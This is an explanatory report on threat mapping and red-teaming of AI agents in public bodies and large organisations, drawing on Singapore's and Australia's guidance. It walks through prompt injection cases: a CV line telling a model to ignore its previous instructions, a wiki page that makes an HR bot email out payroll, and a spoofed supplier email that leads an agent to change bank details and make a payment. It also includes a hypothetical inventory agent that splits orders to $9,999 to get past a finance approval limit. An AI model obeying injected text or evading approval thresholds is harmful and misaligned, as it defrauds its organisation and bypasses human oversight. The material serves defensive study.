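# Cross-departmental threat mapping and red-teaming for AI agents in public bodies and large organisations

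## Why AI agents create security risks across departments

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or code. Public bodies and large companies are giving agents access to several departments' records, payments and correspondence. Such an agent can fail, or an attacker can misuse it, in ways that no single department is well placed to notice. Two practices address this problem. In threat mapping, departments work out together what an agent can reach, who could misuse it, how they could do so, and what damage could result. In red-teaming, an authorised team attacks the system to find weaknesses before they lead to a real attack or an accident. Both practices tend to find weaknesses, but it is much harder to learn whether anyone fixed them, whether the fixes held, and whether they reduced harm.

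### What an agent adds to a chatbot

An agent that handles purchasing, for example, is built around a model that reads and produces text. The organisation gives the model written instructions (its goal, and what it must not do) and connects it to tools, which are ordinary software that sends an email or changes a database record when the model issues a command. A memory carries information from one step to the next. Permissions determine which commands the organisation's other systems will carry out. Much the same parts appear in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote in May 2026 with two US agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance adds that some agents can also create sub-agents to handle part of a task.

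Like an agent, a chatbot has a model, instructions and often a memory, but it gives its text to a person, who decides what to do with it. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that manipulating a chatbot produces incorrect text, while manipulating a system with tools produces incorrect actions. If someone tricks a chatbot into misreading an invoice, a clerk may well catch the error, but if someone tricks the purchasing agent, it may pay the invoice before anyone can check.

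### Instructions hidden in ordinary documents

Attackers can trick an agent with prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow their instructions. They do not need access to the agent. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in material that the system reads for its work. For an agent, that material includes every email and web page it opens.

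David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece to warn colleagues against assuming that prompt injection can be fixed the way SQL injection was. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Developers learned to stop it by building queries so that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and it processes the organisation's instructions and the candidate's CV in the same way. Marking off the untrusted parts lowers the odds of a successful attack, but blocking known phrases does little because an attacker can keep rewording them. He is arguing from how the models work, and he claims only that a complete fix may never come. If he is right,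 an organisation has to plan for attacks that succeed, and the damage they cause will depend on what the agent can do.

This is why the rule of least privilege, that an agent should have only the access its task needs, matters so much. *LLM agents security duality* traces the rule to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper on computer security, and the ways of breaking it have hardly changed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

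A stricter version, which David C takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a supplier's email would then have no more power than the supplier. The rule is good but awkward, because organisations often want a purchasing agent so that it can read the supplier's email and act on it.

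### The confused deputy

Security engineers call the underlying failure the "confused deputy" problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, let customers name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

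The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the company and the customer and had no way to keep the two separate. He also observed that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only after somebody granted the licence. In a large organisation, one team can test an agent thoroughly and another can later make it unsafe by widening a permission.

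With AI agents, the same failure comes in two versions that people tend to confuse. The first involves a real employee. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show all staff salaries. The employee isn't permitted to access the HR database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee gets data they couldn't have obtained from the database directly. Checking the employee's own permission before each action would prevent this.

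That check does less against an outsider who plants an instruction in a document. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines this version of the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The person whose task the agent is performing may be fully entitled to make payments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical case that requires no stolen password or bypassed access control. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the restriction that the job is read-only. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment service executes the order because it can verify who is calling but not why.

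Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate token for each file, which both named the file and authorised writing to it, so that the two authorities could not be confused. This is harder to do in an agent because the model's choices are probabilistic, the authority passes through people, sub-agents and outside services, and the hostile request looks like any other content.

### A procurement agent, seen from four departments

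The six-agency guidance illustrates these risks with a scenario in which an organisation deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. Then an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access. The attacker can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action took place under the agent's identity.

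The agencies invented the scenario to illustrate a mechanism, so it does not show how often such incidents happen. They do not divide it by department, but most large organisations would, so the next question is what information each department would have.

Procurement staff would see an agent doing its job. Approvals go through, vendors get replies, and contract changes come from the system that procurement set up to handle contracts. Nothing on a buyer's screen shows that a request began in a minor tool.

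Finance might check a suspicious payment against the approval and the contract and find that all three agree, because the attacker reached all of them through the same agent. Many financial controls rely on two people or departments keeping separate records. An agent that can write to both records removes that separation, without anyone having decided to remove it.

A lawyer who opened the altered contract might well spot the change, since the legal department knows what the parties signed. But lawyers have little reason to reopen a signed contract before a dispute, and they don't watch payments. Legal may also have reviewed the terms for the minor tool as a small software purchase, without knowing that the tool would end up one step from the bank account.

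IT can find most of the technical facts, such as which tools connect to the agent, which account it uses and what that account did yesterday, but it lacks the business context. An engineer reading the log sees a known agent using permissions it holds, and cannot tell whether the vendor was owed the money. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore also the unit of accountability. Here the principal is the agent, so the log traces the payment only as far as the agent.

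Each department controls one part of the path from the tool to the payment, and each part looks harmless alone. Someone has to examine the parts together before an attacker does.

### Mapping proposes paths and red-teaming tests some of them

Threat mapping lays them side by side. Security texts call its core threat modelling. The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines this as risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of something such as an application, a system or a piece of data. Mapping across departments adds the people who know what the data and the payments are for. For the procurement agent, they would list what it can read and change, ask who could influence each input, and then follow the consequences through to the payment. One technique for the second step is taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through an agent's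 workflow and marks every step it can influence.

Threat mapping produces a set of proposed attack paths, some of which will be wrong. For example, a false payment may fail because the bank holds any payment to a new vendor for a day and a clerk phones to confirm it. A red team tests the paths by attempting them under rules of engagement, which are written limits covering its targets, permitted actions, contacts and conditions for stopping. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt, in realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. For the procurement agent, this would mean trying to get a false payment approved, rather than just making the model say something odd. A successful attack proves that a path exists, but a failed attack proves little because another team with another week might have succeeded. Paths that nobody had time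 to try remain unconfirmed.

Audits, benchmarks and monitoring serve different purposes from red-teaming. An audit establishes whether an organisation followed a rule or standard. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats an older warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that an organisation that treats it as one may learn less about its weaknesses because people share less. A benchmark gives many models the same fixed tasks to compare their scores. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes its work as going beyond such model tests by imitating real attacks on whole systems. Monitoring means observing the live agent, which can catch what every earlier test missed. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack.

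The categories in the six agencies' guidance overlap, with red-teaming given its own heading and red-team exercises also listed under monitoring and auditing.

### The dispute over what AI red-teaming means

Many advocates of AI red-teaming disagree about what it is. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the name to an 1812 Prussian war game in which red pieces represented the enemy, and follow the practice through Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency's computer security teams of the 1980s. They see red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole project. They say it should involve managers, lawyers and risk staff, and should start before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. They criticise AI companies for narrowing it to finding flaws in finished models.

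Practitioners describe red-teaming more narrowly, and in different ways. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a tester at an outsourcing firm described simulating hackers to find faults in networks and systems, while a risk manager compared the work to content moderation done in advance. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes a shift towards the second kind of work, in which testers provoke a model into giving undesired answers. Red-teaming in *Reality Check* (2025) includes public challenges, in which ordinary people test a system alongside experts.

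A team that understands red-teaming as moderation could spend a month testing a procurement agent, report truthfully that it never writes anything offensive, and never try to make it move money. The research literature of the time also leaned towards moderation. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers and found that 69 dealt only with risks whose definition and seriousness people dispute, typically hate speech. Just 19 dealt only with harms that the researchers classified as unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information.

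Feffer and colleagues also examined six real red-teaming exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often gave so few details of their fixes that an outsider could not tell whether they had dealt with the problem. Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming could decline into "approval-stamping", where a company cites the exercise as an assurance without reporting the findings or fixes. They therefore argue that the broadest claims for red-teaming verge on security theatre.

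The charge against red-teaming has limits. By the same account, red-teaming in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The evidence also covers only what companies disclosed, and some may have made repairs that they never described. The exercises all took place before 2024 and tested models and chatbots, not agents with access to a payment system. The point about follow-up still holds, and people on the other side of the argument largely concede it. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from the US non-profit, urges the next administration to require independent and recurring red-teaming, but cautions that a system that has been tested and repaired is "safer" in the areas the team investigated, not simply "safe". Majumdar and colleagues consider red-teaming a mere performance if the organisation doesn't track its findings, fix them in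 order of risk and verify the fixes.

### Four levels of evidence

That complaint suggests questions to ask of any mapping or red-teaming exercise. Below, a "finding" is a weakness that the exercise recorded, and the examples come from an imagined test of the procurement agent.

1. **Were weaknesses found?** The red team takes over the minor tool in a test copy of the system and gets a false payment approved.
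2. **Were they fixed?** IT removes the agent's power to approve payments and gives the decision back to a person in finance.
3. **Did the fixes survive a retest?** The team repeats the attack, along with reworded and rerouted variants of it, and no false payment goes through.
4. **Did harm fall?** Over the following year the organisation loses less to false payments than before, or less than comparable organisations that made no such change.

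Reporting a weakness in an AI system does not ensure that it gets fixed. In one case described by Feffer and colleagues, researchers told OpenAI about an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI changed the product to make the attack less likely to succeed, but only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after notifying the company. Feffer and colleagues call this a rare exception, because most of the reported weaknesses they examined persisted.

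A retest needs to include variants of the attack because a fix may block one wording and miss another. The fourth level is the hardest to reach, and a lack of incidents doesn't show that it has been reached. In the procurement scenario, the logs look legitimate throughout, so a year without a reported fraud could mean that the fix worked, that nobody attacked, or that somebody attacked and finance hasn't noticed yet.

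## Singapore's method for mapping an agent's workflow

In the procurement scenario, the attacker's path ran through four departments, and each department's part looked harmless. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) has published a method for connecting such parts in *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. CSA developed the addendum with industry, other government bodies and international partners, and wrote it for "system owners", the people responsible for a particular AI system.

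The agency consulted the public on a draft from 22 October to 31 December 2025 and published the addendum on 17 June 2026. AmChamSG (2026), the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, welcomed the draft, including its taint tracing and illustrated workflow maps. The chamber also valued CSA's confirmation that the addendum is an informational supplement that nobody has to implement. We therefore can't infer from the addendum's publication how many organisations use the method.

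### Four steps, and who carries them out

The addendum keeps the four steps of CSA's 2024 guidance. The system owner assesses the risks, then decides which to address first based on their impact and the available resources. Next, the owner chooses and implements controls. Last, the owner reviews the remaining risk and either reduces it further or accepts it.

That sequence could also be used for other systems, such as cash machines. Most of the new material is in the first step, where CSA has owners identify risks from what the agent can do, for example by mapping its workflow and marking where an attacker could exploit a weakness.

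CSA divides the controls among decision makers, AI practitioners and security staff. This is useful because an engineer can build a limit on payments but should not decide whether the agent has one, and a manager who accepts a remaining risk needs to know that the decision was theirs to make. However, these are roles in running a technical system, which is a weakness when an agent works across departments. The lawyer who knows what the supplier signed and the accounts clerk who knows which payments look odd can take part only as decision makers, and only if somebody thinks to invite them.

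### What the agent can do

The addendum's list of capabilities comes from the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, built at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, define a capability as an action that the system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. They list thirteen, in three groups:

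- **Cognitive:** planning and managing goals, delegating to other agents, and choosing tools.
- **Interaction:** conversing with people, handling images and sound, sending official communications, making business transactions, searching the internet, operating a computer's screen and mouse, and connecting to other software.
- **Operational:** running code, managing files and data, and changing system settings.

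Khoo and colleagues argue for listing an agent's capabilities rather than its tools, because several search products do the same job, while a single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code. Rules written for each tool would be too fine-grained and would soon be out of date. A capability list also lets an organisation apply more scrutiny to systems that can do more. People outside IT can understand an entry such as "this agent can send official letters", which matters a good deal when the map needs a lawyer's help.

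Under the method's definitions, an agent has the official communication capability only if it can publish to outsiders without human oversight. If a clerk reads each letter and presses send, the agent lacks that capability, even though the model wrote every word. Adding or removing this approval step can therefore change the agent's risk profile, but the step provides oversight only if the clerk keeps reading the letters.

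To get from capabilities to risks, an organisation writes a risk register, a reference list in which each entry has three parts. The risk must originate in an element of the system, which can be a component such as the model, a design choice such as access controls, or a capability. It must involve one of three failures: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. It must also lead to at least one of nine hazards, which range from data breaches to discriminatory content. In one of the framework's examples, a malicious website uses prompt injection against an agent. The element is the capability to search the internet, the failure is manipulation by an outsider, and the hazard could be any of the nine.

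Combining the parts mechanically produces some risks that make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only those supported by academic research or industry cases. This filter is sensible for a general risk register but suits a map of one organisation less well, because no published study will cover details such as how that organisation's supplier database feeds its payment system.

### How freely it can act

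A capability list does not show the order in which an agent does things, or who decides that order. CSA grades this with autonomy levels from 0 to 3. The numbering matches a scheme that Rich Harang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA published in 2025, which sorts systems by the shape of their workflow:

- **Level 0:** a request goes to the model and an answer comes back.
- **Level 1:** the system makes several model or tool calls, in an order that the developers fixed in advance.
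- **Level 2:** the model's output decides which branch the workflow takes, but the workflow never returns to an earlier step.
- **Level 3:** the workflow can loop, so the model can look at a result and try again, as often as it likes.

A system's level determines how many paths an analyst has to check when mapping it. A level 1 system has one path, which an analyst can trace in an afternoon. At level 2, the analyst can still draw every branch. A level 3 agent with six tools can take five actions in 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 different sequences, and it may take more than five actions.

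A high level does not by itself make an agent dangerous. A level 1 system that pays every invoice it receives could do far more damage than a level 3 agent that searches a public library catalogue.

### Following untrusted data

Taint tracing is a way to map a workflow that has too many paths to list. The programming language Perl has had a "taint mode" since 1989, which stops a program from using outside data in risky operations until the program has checked it. To apply the same idea to an agent, the analyst marks every source that an outsider could write to, such as an inbox or a web page. Anything the agent produces after reading marked material is also marked, including its plans, notes and messages to other agents. The analyst then looks for places where marked material reaches a sensitive tool. Each of these places needs a control, either a check that cleans the data before it reaches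 the tool or a person who approves the action.

In an ordinary program, an analyst can often show that outside data never affected a given variable. A language model doesn't keep instructions and data apart, so the safe assumption is that any outside data it reads affects all of its output.

*Securing Agentic AI: A Discussion Paper*, which CSA produced with the research organisation FAR.AI in October 2025, gives an invented example of an attack that this mapping catches. A company has an HR chatbot that answers employees' questions by reading the internal wiki. An attacker edits a page called "Laptop Setup" and adds hidden instructions for the bot to export last month's payroll file and email it to an outside address whenever someone asks about payroll. Later, an employee asks how to check a payslip from a laptop. The bot retrieves the page, follows the hidden instructions and sends the file.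 No firewall blocks the email, because the bot used a legitimate email tool with valid credentials.

The taint starts at the wiki page and passes to the bot when it reads the page, then to the export request and the email. The employee's question is harmless, so a filter on what employees type would find nothing. The map also shows several places to cut the path. HR could decide that a bot answering questions doesn't need to export payroll files, IT could block outside addresses, and someone could restrict who edits the pages that the bot reads. The wiki probably belongs to IT and the payroll file to HR, so neither department would see the whole path on its own.

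The discussion paper also shows how a system's design affects the spread of injected instructions. In a looping agent, each turn can bring in more untrusted text, and injected instructions can build up or persist. A coordinating agent that handles both untrusted data and sensitive tools is a particularly valuable target. When many agents pass messages to each other, an instruction planted in one can spread to the others.

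Automated client onboarding, which CSA works through in the addendum alongside coding assistants and fraud detection, is harder than the HR chatbot. The chatbot could do without the laptop page, but an onboarding system has to read what applicants send, because its job is to judge those documents, and any applicant may be a fraudster. Every conclusion it reaches about a client therefore carries the mark, and blocking marked data would mean accepting no clients. The map can show where marked data leads to a consequence, such as opening an account or recording that an identity check succeeded, so that the bank can put an independent check there. That check has to use something the applicant did not supply, because a second agent that rereads the same passport scan can follow the same hidden instruction.

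Human review is the usual choice. The discussion paper cites industry surveys in which early pilots in financial services reportedly had up to 60% fewer risk events when people validated the final outputs. That figure is a best case, and the surveys came from a consultancy and a bank.

Onboarding also shows the main practical problem with taint tracing, which is that it marks too much. Once a level 3 agent has read one outside email, everything it does for the rest of the session is suspect. If a person must approve every suspect action, they will soon be approving hundreds a day without reading them. Developers can limit the spread by starting a fresh session for each case, or by having the model fill in a form with fixed fields, which ordinary software then checks. A field that accepts only an invoice number can't carry an instruction, but fixed fields can still contain false data, such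 as an attacker's bank account number in the same format as a supplier's.

### When the vendor hides the workflow

Many organisations will buy an agent without ever seeing its prompts, memory or the order of its steps. They can't trace taint through the vendor's system, but they can treat the whole service as one box and map what goes in and out.

The customer knows which inboxes and folders it connected, who can write to them, which permissions it granted, and which of its own records the service can change. If it draws the service as a single box, it should assume that any input can influence any output. This is cruder than a proper trace and marks some paths that the vendor has closed, but it doesn't rely on the vendor's claims. For the HR chatbot, a box with "wiki pages" going in and "email to any address" coming out would have been enough to raise the question of whether a wiki page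 could influence the emails.

The discussion paper describes how responsibility may be split. One company builds the model and is responsible for problems such as poisoned training data, another supplies the tools for building and running agents and is responsible for the infrastructure, and the customer uses the agent and is responsible for the data it takes in and the privileges it holds. No single party can guarantee the whole system's security, so the customer can ask the vendor whether the service keeps memory between sessions, whether one client's data can reach another's, which outside services it calls, and how the customer will hear about changes. If the vendor won't answer, the customer can still narrow the agent's permissions. The paper's survey of government agencies and companies found that many agents start with read-only access and earn limited write access later, which is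 a reasonable approach to a system that nobody can inspect.

### A map of the procurement agent

The following map is an illustration with invented figures, and neither CSA nor GovTech has published it. It shows whether a supplier's email could lead the procurement agent to make a false payment, whereas in the earlier scenario the attacker came in through a minor tool.

The departments first list what the agent touches.

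| What the agent touches | What it can do there | Who can influence the contents | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier inbox | Read and reply | Anyone who has the address | Procurement |
| Contract repository | Read and edit | Legal staff, and suppliers through their drafts | Legal |
| Supplier records, including bank details | Read and edit | Finance clerks and the agent | Finance |
| Invoice approvals | Approve | Procurement managers and the agent | Procurement |
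| Payment tool | Order a payment of any size | Finance staff and the agent | Finance |
| The agent's notes | Read and write | The author of anything the agent has read | IT |

In GovTech's terms, the agent's capabilities are official communication, business transactions, and file and data management. It is at level 3 because it chooses its own next step and can loop.

The trace starts with an attacker who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice, a note saying that the supplier has changed banks, and hidden instructions for the agent to update the record before paying. This email is the source of the taint. The agent reads it and writes itself a note, "supplier has new bank details", which is marked as tainted. The agent then opens the contract, which is clean, and compares it with the invoice. The result of the comparison is also marked, because the model that produced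 it has read the email.

Next the agent changes the bank details in the supplier record. The group should spend the most time on this step, because the mark disappears here. Finance treats the supplier record as its trusted source, and any clerk or other agent who later checks the payment against it will find that the two match. The agent then approves the invoice and orders the payment.

The group scores the path by multiplying impact by likelihood, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Finance says the largest contract is billed at $2 million an invoice and the payment tool has no upper limit, so the impact is 5, "very severe". IT says criminals take over suppliers' mailboxes fairly often and anyone can write to the inbox, so the likelihood is 4. The score is 20 out of 25.

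They then divide the controls among CSA's three roles. The decision makers, from procurement and finance, remove the agent's permission to edit bank details. When a supplier reports a change, a finance clerk will phone the number in the signed contract, and the departments accept that some payments will be a day late. The AI practitioners add software outside the model that flags any session in which the agent has read outside mail. Someone in finance reviews payments from a flagged session before they go out, using the original email and the contract rather than only the agent's summary, which is tainted. Security staff give the agent separate credentials for reading mail and for ordering payments, and set an alert for any attempt to edit bank details, which the agent no longer has a reason to make.

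The group then scores the path again with those controls in place. The impact is still 5, because a false payment that gets through could be for $2 million. They estimate that the likelihood has fallen to 1, "rare", so the new score is 5.

That 1 is a guess, because it assumes that the clerk really makes the phone call and that the flag can't be bypassed. Only a red team could test either assumption. Even so, three departments learned from the map that the supplier record they all relied on was open to anyone who could send an email.

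### What a score of 5 means

The group used this matrix, in which each cell is the impact multiplied by the likelihood:

| Impact | Likelihood 1 (rare) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highly likely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 (very severe)** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| **4** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| **3** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **1 (negligible)** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

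Suppose the agent also often sends suppliers two acknowledgement emails for each invoice. The impact is negligible but the error is highly likely, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5. This ranks it equal to a $2 million theft on the list of remaining risks.

Whether the tie is absurd depends on what the levels stand for. Suppose each step up in impact multiplies the loss by ten, from $200 at level 1 to $2 million at level 5, and each step up in likelihood multiplies the frequency by ten, from once in a thousand years to ten times a year. The rare theft and the constant nuisance then both cost an average of $2,000 a year ($2 million divided by 1,000, and $200 times 10), so the tie is correct on average.

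The ranking is worse for other cells. A risk with impact 2 and likelihood 3 costs $2,000 once in ten years, or $200 a year, and scores 6. It therefore ranks above the theft, although its average cost is a tenth as large. The error comes from multiplying the scores. When each step on a scale represents a tenfold increase, adding the scores ranks the risks by average cost. On these assumptions, the only cells that multiplying puts in the wrong order are the two corners that score 5, one of which contains catastrophes that safeguards have made unlikely. Both corners should rank above the cells that score 6.

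Average cost may be the wrong measure, because losing $2 million in a morning might close a small organisation that could absorb $2,000 of nuisance every year. The average also depends on the judgement that the theft happens once in a thousand years, and nobody has data to support that. If it happens once in a hundred years, the average loss is ten times higher.

The best-known published criticism is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can rate the smaller risk higher. He found that when the more severe events are less frequent, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Security controls tend to produce this pattern because organisations put the most protection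 around whatever would hurt them most.

Defenders of risk matrices reply that nobody should read them so literally. They value the disagreement that emerges when people from different departments have to say how bad and how likely they think something is. Cox concluded only that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. The defence seems right for the start of the procurement exercise, when a path that scores 20 goes to the top of the agenda and it hardly matters whether it should have scored 16.

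The defence is weaker at the last of CSA's four steps, where a low score becomes a reason to accept the risk. An organisation can protect itself with little effort by writing the two scores separately, as "impact 5, likelihood 1", and by requiring a named executive to accept any risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely. In the procurement case, that would probably prompt somebody to ask for a payment ceiling, which would lower the impact whether or not the guess about likelihood was right.

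### Two other ways to start a map

CSA's method starts from what the agent can do and follows the data. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, starts from the attacks instead. Its *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025) describes fifteen threats, including memory poisoning, tool misuse, manipulation of the agent's goals, and overwhelming the people who are supposed to approve its actions.

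A list like OWASP's is a good check on a finished map. The procurement group relied on a person in finance to approve flagged payments and didn't ask what would happen if an attacker sent three hundred invoices on the last day of the month. Checking their map against the list would have reminded them to ask. They would still have had to find out for themselves that the mark disappears in the supplier record, because that depends on how this organisation uses its data.

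The security researcher Ken Huang introduced MAESTRO in 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body also known as CSA. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model, through its data and software framework, up to the wider ecosystem of agents and users. Analysts look for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross between layers. The method suits engineers who can see the whole system. A customer that buys its agent from a vendor sees little of the lower layers, and the layers are technical and don't correspond to departments.

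Khoo and colleagues discuss MAESTRO, OWASP's work and NVIDIA's taint tracing together, and call this kind of threat modelling "highly complex, especially for developers untrained in cybersecurity". They also object that the controls rely heavily on human oversight, and they think detailed, custom assessments of every agent are unsustainable. The addendum therefore combines GovTech's capability list with a technique that GovTech's own researchers think is too difficult for many of its likely users.

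An organisation can still use the two together if it doesn't apply both to every agent. A project manager could screen an agent against the thirteen capabilities in an hour. That is probably enough for an agent that only searches public web pages and drafts summaries for a person to read. An agent that reads outside mail and makes payments also needs the trace, and the organisation should find someone trained to do it. For the procurement agent, the screen alone would have shown only what everyone already knew, that handling transactions makes it risky.

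### Whether the methods find more threats

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether teams find more threats with the addendum, the GovTech framework, the OWASP list or MAESTRO than without them, or a study of whether organisations that use them suffer less harm. AmChamSG, a business group, praised the scenarios and case studies in CSA's draft as effective illustrations, but that was its opinion from reading the draft. Khoo and colleagues back each risk in their draft register with a real example or an academic study, which is good evidence that the risks exist but doesn't show that a team with the register will spot them in its own system.

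Khoo and colleagues point out that a benchmark can test whether a model will go through with fraud or a multi-step cyberattack, but it doesn't help developers identify the full range of attacks on their particular application.

Research on older forms of threat modelling gives some reason for caution. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen had students apply STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six types of threat, to a software design. Relatively few of the threats they reported were wrong, but they overlooked many others. The result may not carry over to a trained team mapping an agent, because the participants were students and the system had no AI in it. If it does, most of the paths on a finished map will be real, and the main risk will be the paths it leaves out.

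A trial for agents would not be hard to design. Researchers could build a test copy of a procurement agent with known weaknesses, give it to teams from several organisations, and have half of them use CSA's method. The researchers would then count how many weaknesses each team found, how many false ones it reported and how long it took. It would be much harder to compare later harm between organisations that choose to map their agents and those that don't, because serious incidents are rare and the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

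## Australia's studies of agents that interact across teams and organisations

The procurement agent in the last example worked for four departments at once, but departments can also each run their own agent and have the agents pass work to one another. An HR agent might register a new employee, then ask an IT agent to open accounts and a finance agent to set up the employee's pay. A threat map of any one of these agents would leave out failures that arise only when the agents interact.

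The Australian government commissioned two studies of risks in multi-agent systems from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that all belong to one organisation, which can configure and stop each of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to agents that belong to different organisations. The 2026 study was the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*.

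### Six failures that arise between agents

The 2025 report describes six failure modes. The examples below are all hypothetical. Most come from the report, but the two about invoices and contracts adapt its ideas to a pair of departments.

In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes a mistake and the next ones build on it. For example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units", and the procurement agent places rush orders for ten times the materials the factory needs. A human buyer would probably phone the sales department about a tenfold jump, but Reid and colleagues argue that an agent will typically accept the figure. As some evidence for this, their 2026 report cites a study by Barrak in which later agents in a chain corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

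Two agents can miscommunicate even when each does its own job well. For example, a power company's grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail but can't yet carry a full load. The public communications agent takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

Double-checking is less reliable when agents built on the same or similar models make the same mistakes, a problem called monoculture collapse. Suppose procurement's agent checks each invoice and finance's agent checks it again before payment. If both agents run on the same model, a forgery that fools one will probably fool the other. Buying from two vendors may help less than managers expect. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a question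 wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Conformity bias also produces false agreement, but here the agents start with different answers. Legal's agent correctly flags a contract clause as risky, procurement's agent replies confidently that the clause is standard, and legal's agent withdraws the objection. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, and this training also makes them agreeable to other agents. A manager who reads the result sees that two departments agree.

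Reid and colleagues use the term "deficient theory of mind" for cases where an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do. In their example, a retailer's inventory and pricing agents both receive a forecast that demand for retro games consoles will rise by 300%. The inventory agent orders stock assuming prices will stay the same, but the pricing agent raises them by 250%, and the consoles arrive just as customers stop buying.

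Mixed motive dynamics come from conflicting targets. For example, an inventory agent has to keep products in stock, while a cash agent has to limit the cash tied up in them. The cash agent delays orders, so the inventory agent marks every order "critical". The cash agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000, so the inventory agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

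### What separate tests miss

Testing each agent alone would show the inventory agent keeping the shelves full and the cash agent reducing the cash tied up in stock. It would not reveal a $9,999 order, because splitting orders serves no purpose for the inventory agent until the cash agent sets a limit.

Scoring agents separately can also hide a weakness they share. Suppose the two invoice-checking agents each miss 5% of forgeries. If their misses are unrelated, one forgery in 400 gets past both (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). If they miss the same forgeries, one in 20 does. Each agent scores 95% in either case, so the organisation can only find out which is true by giving both agents the same forgeries and comparing their mistakes.

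Testing each agent is still worthwhile, because a test with enough varied charts might have caught the misread forecast. But it wouldn't have shown whether the procurement agent would question a figure of 105,000.

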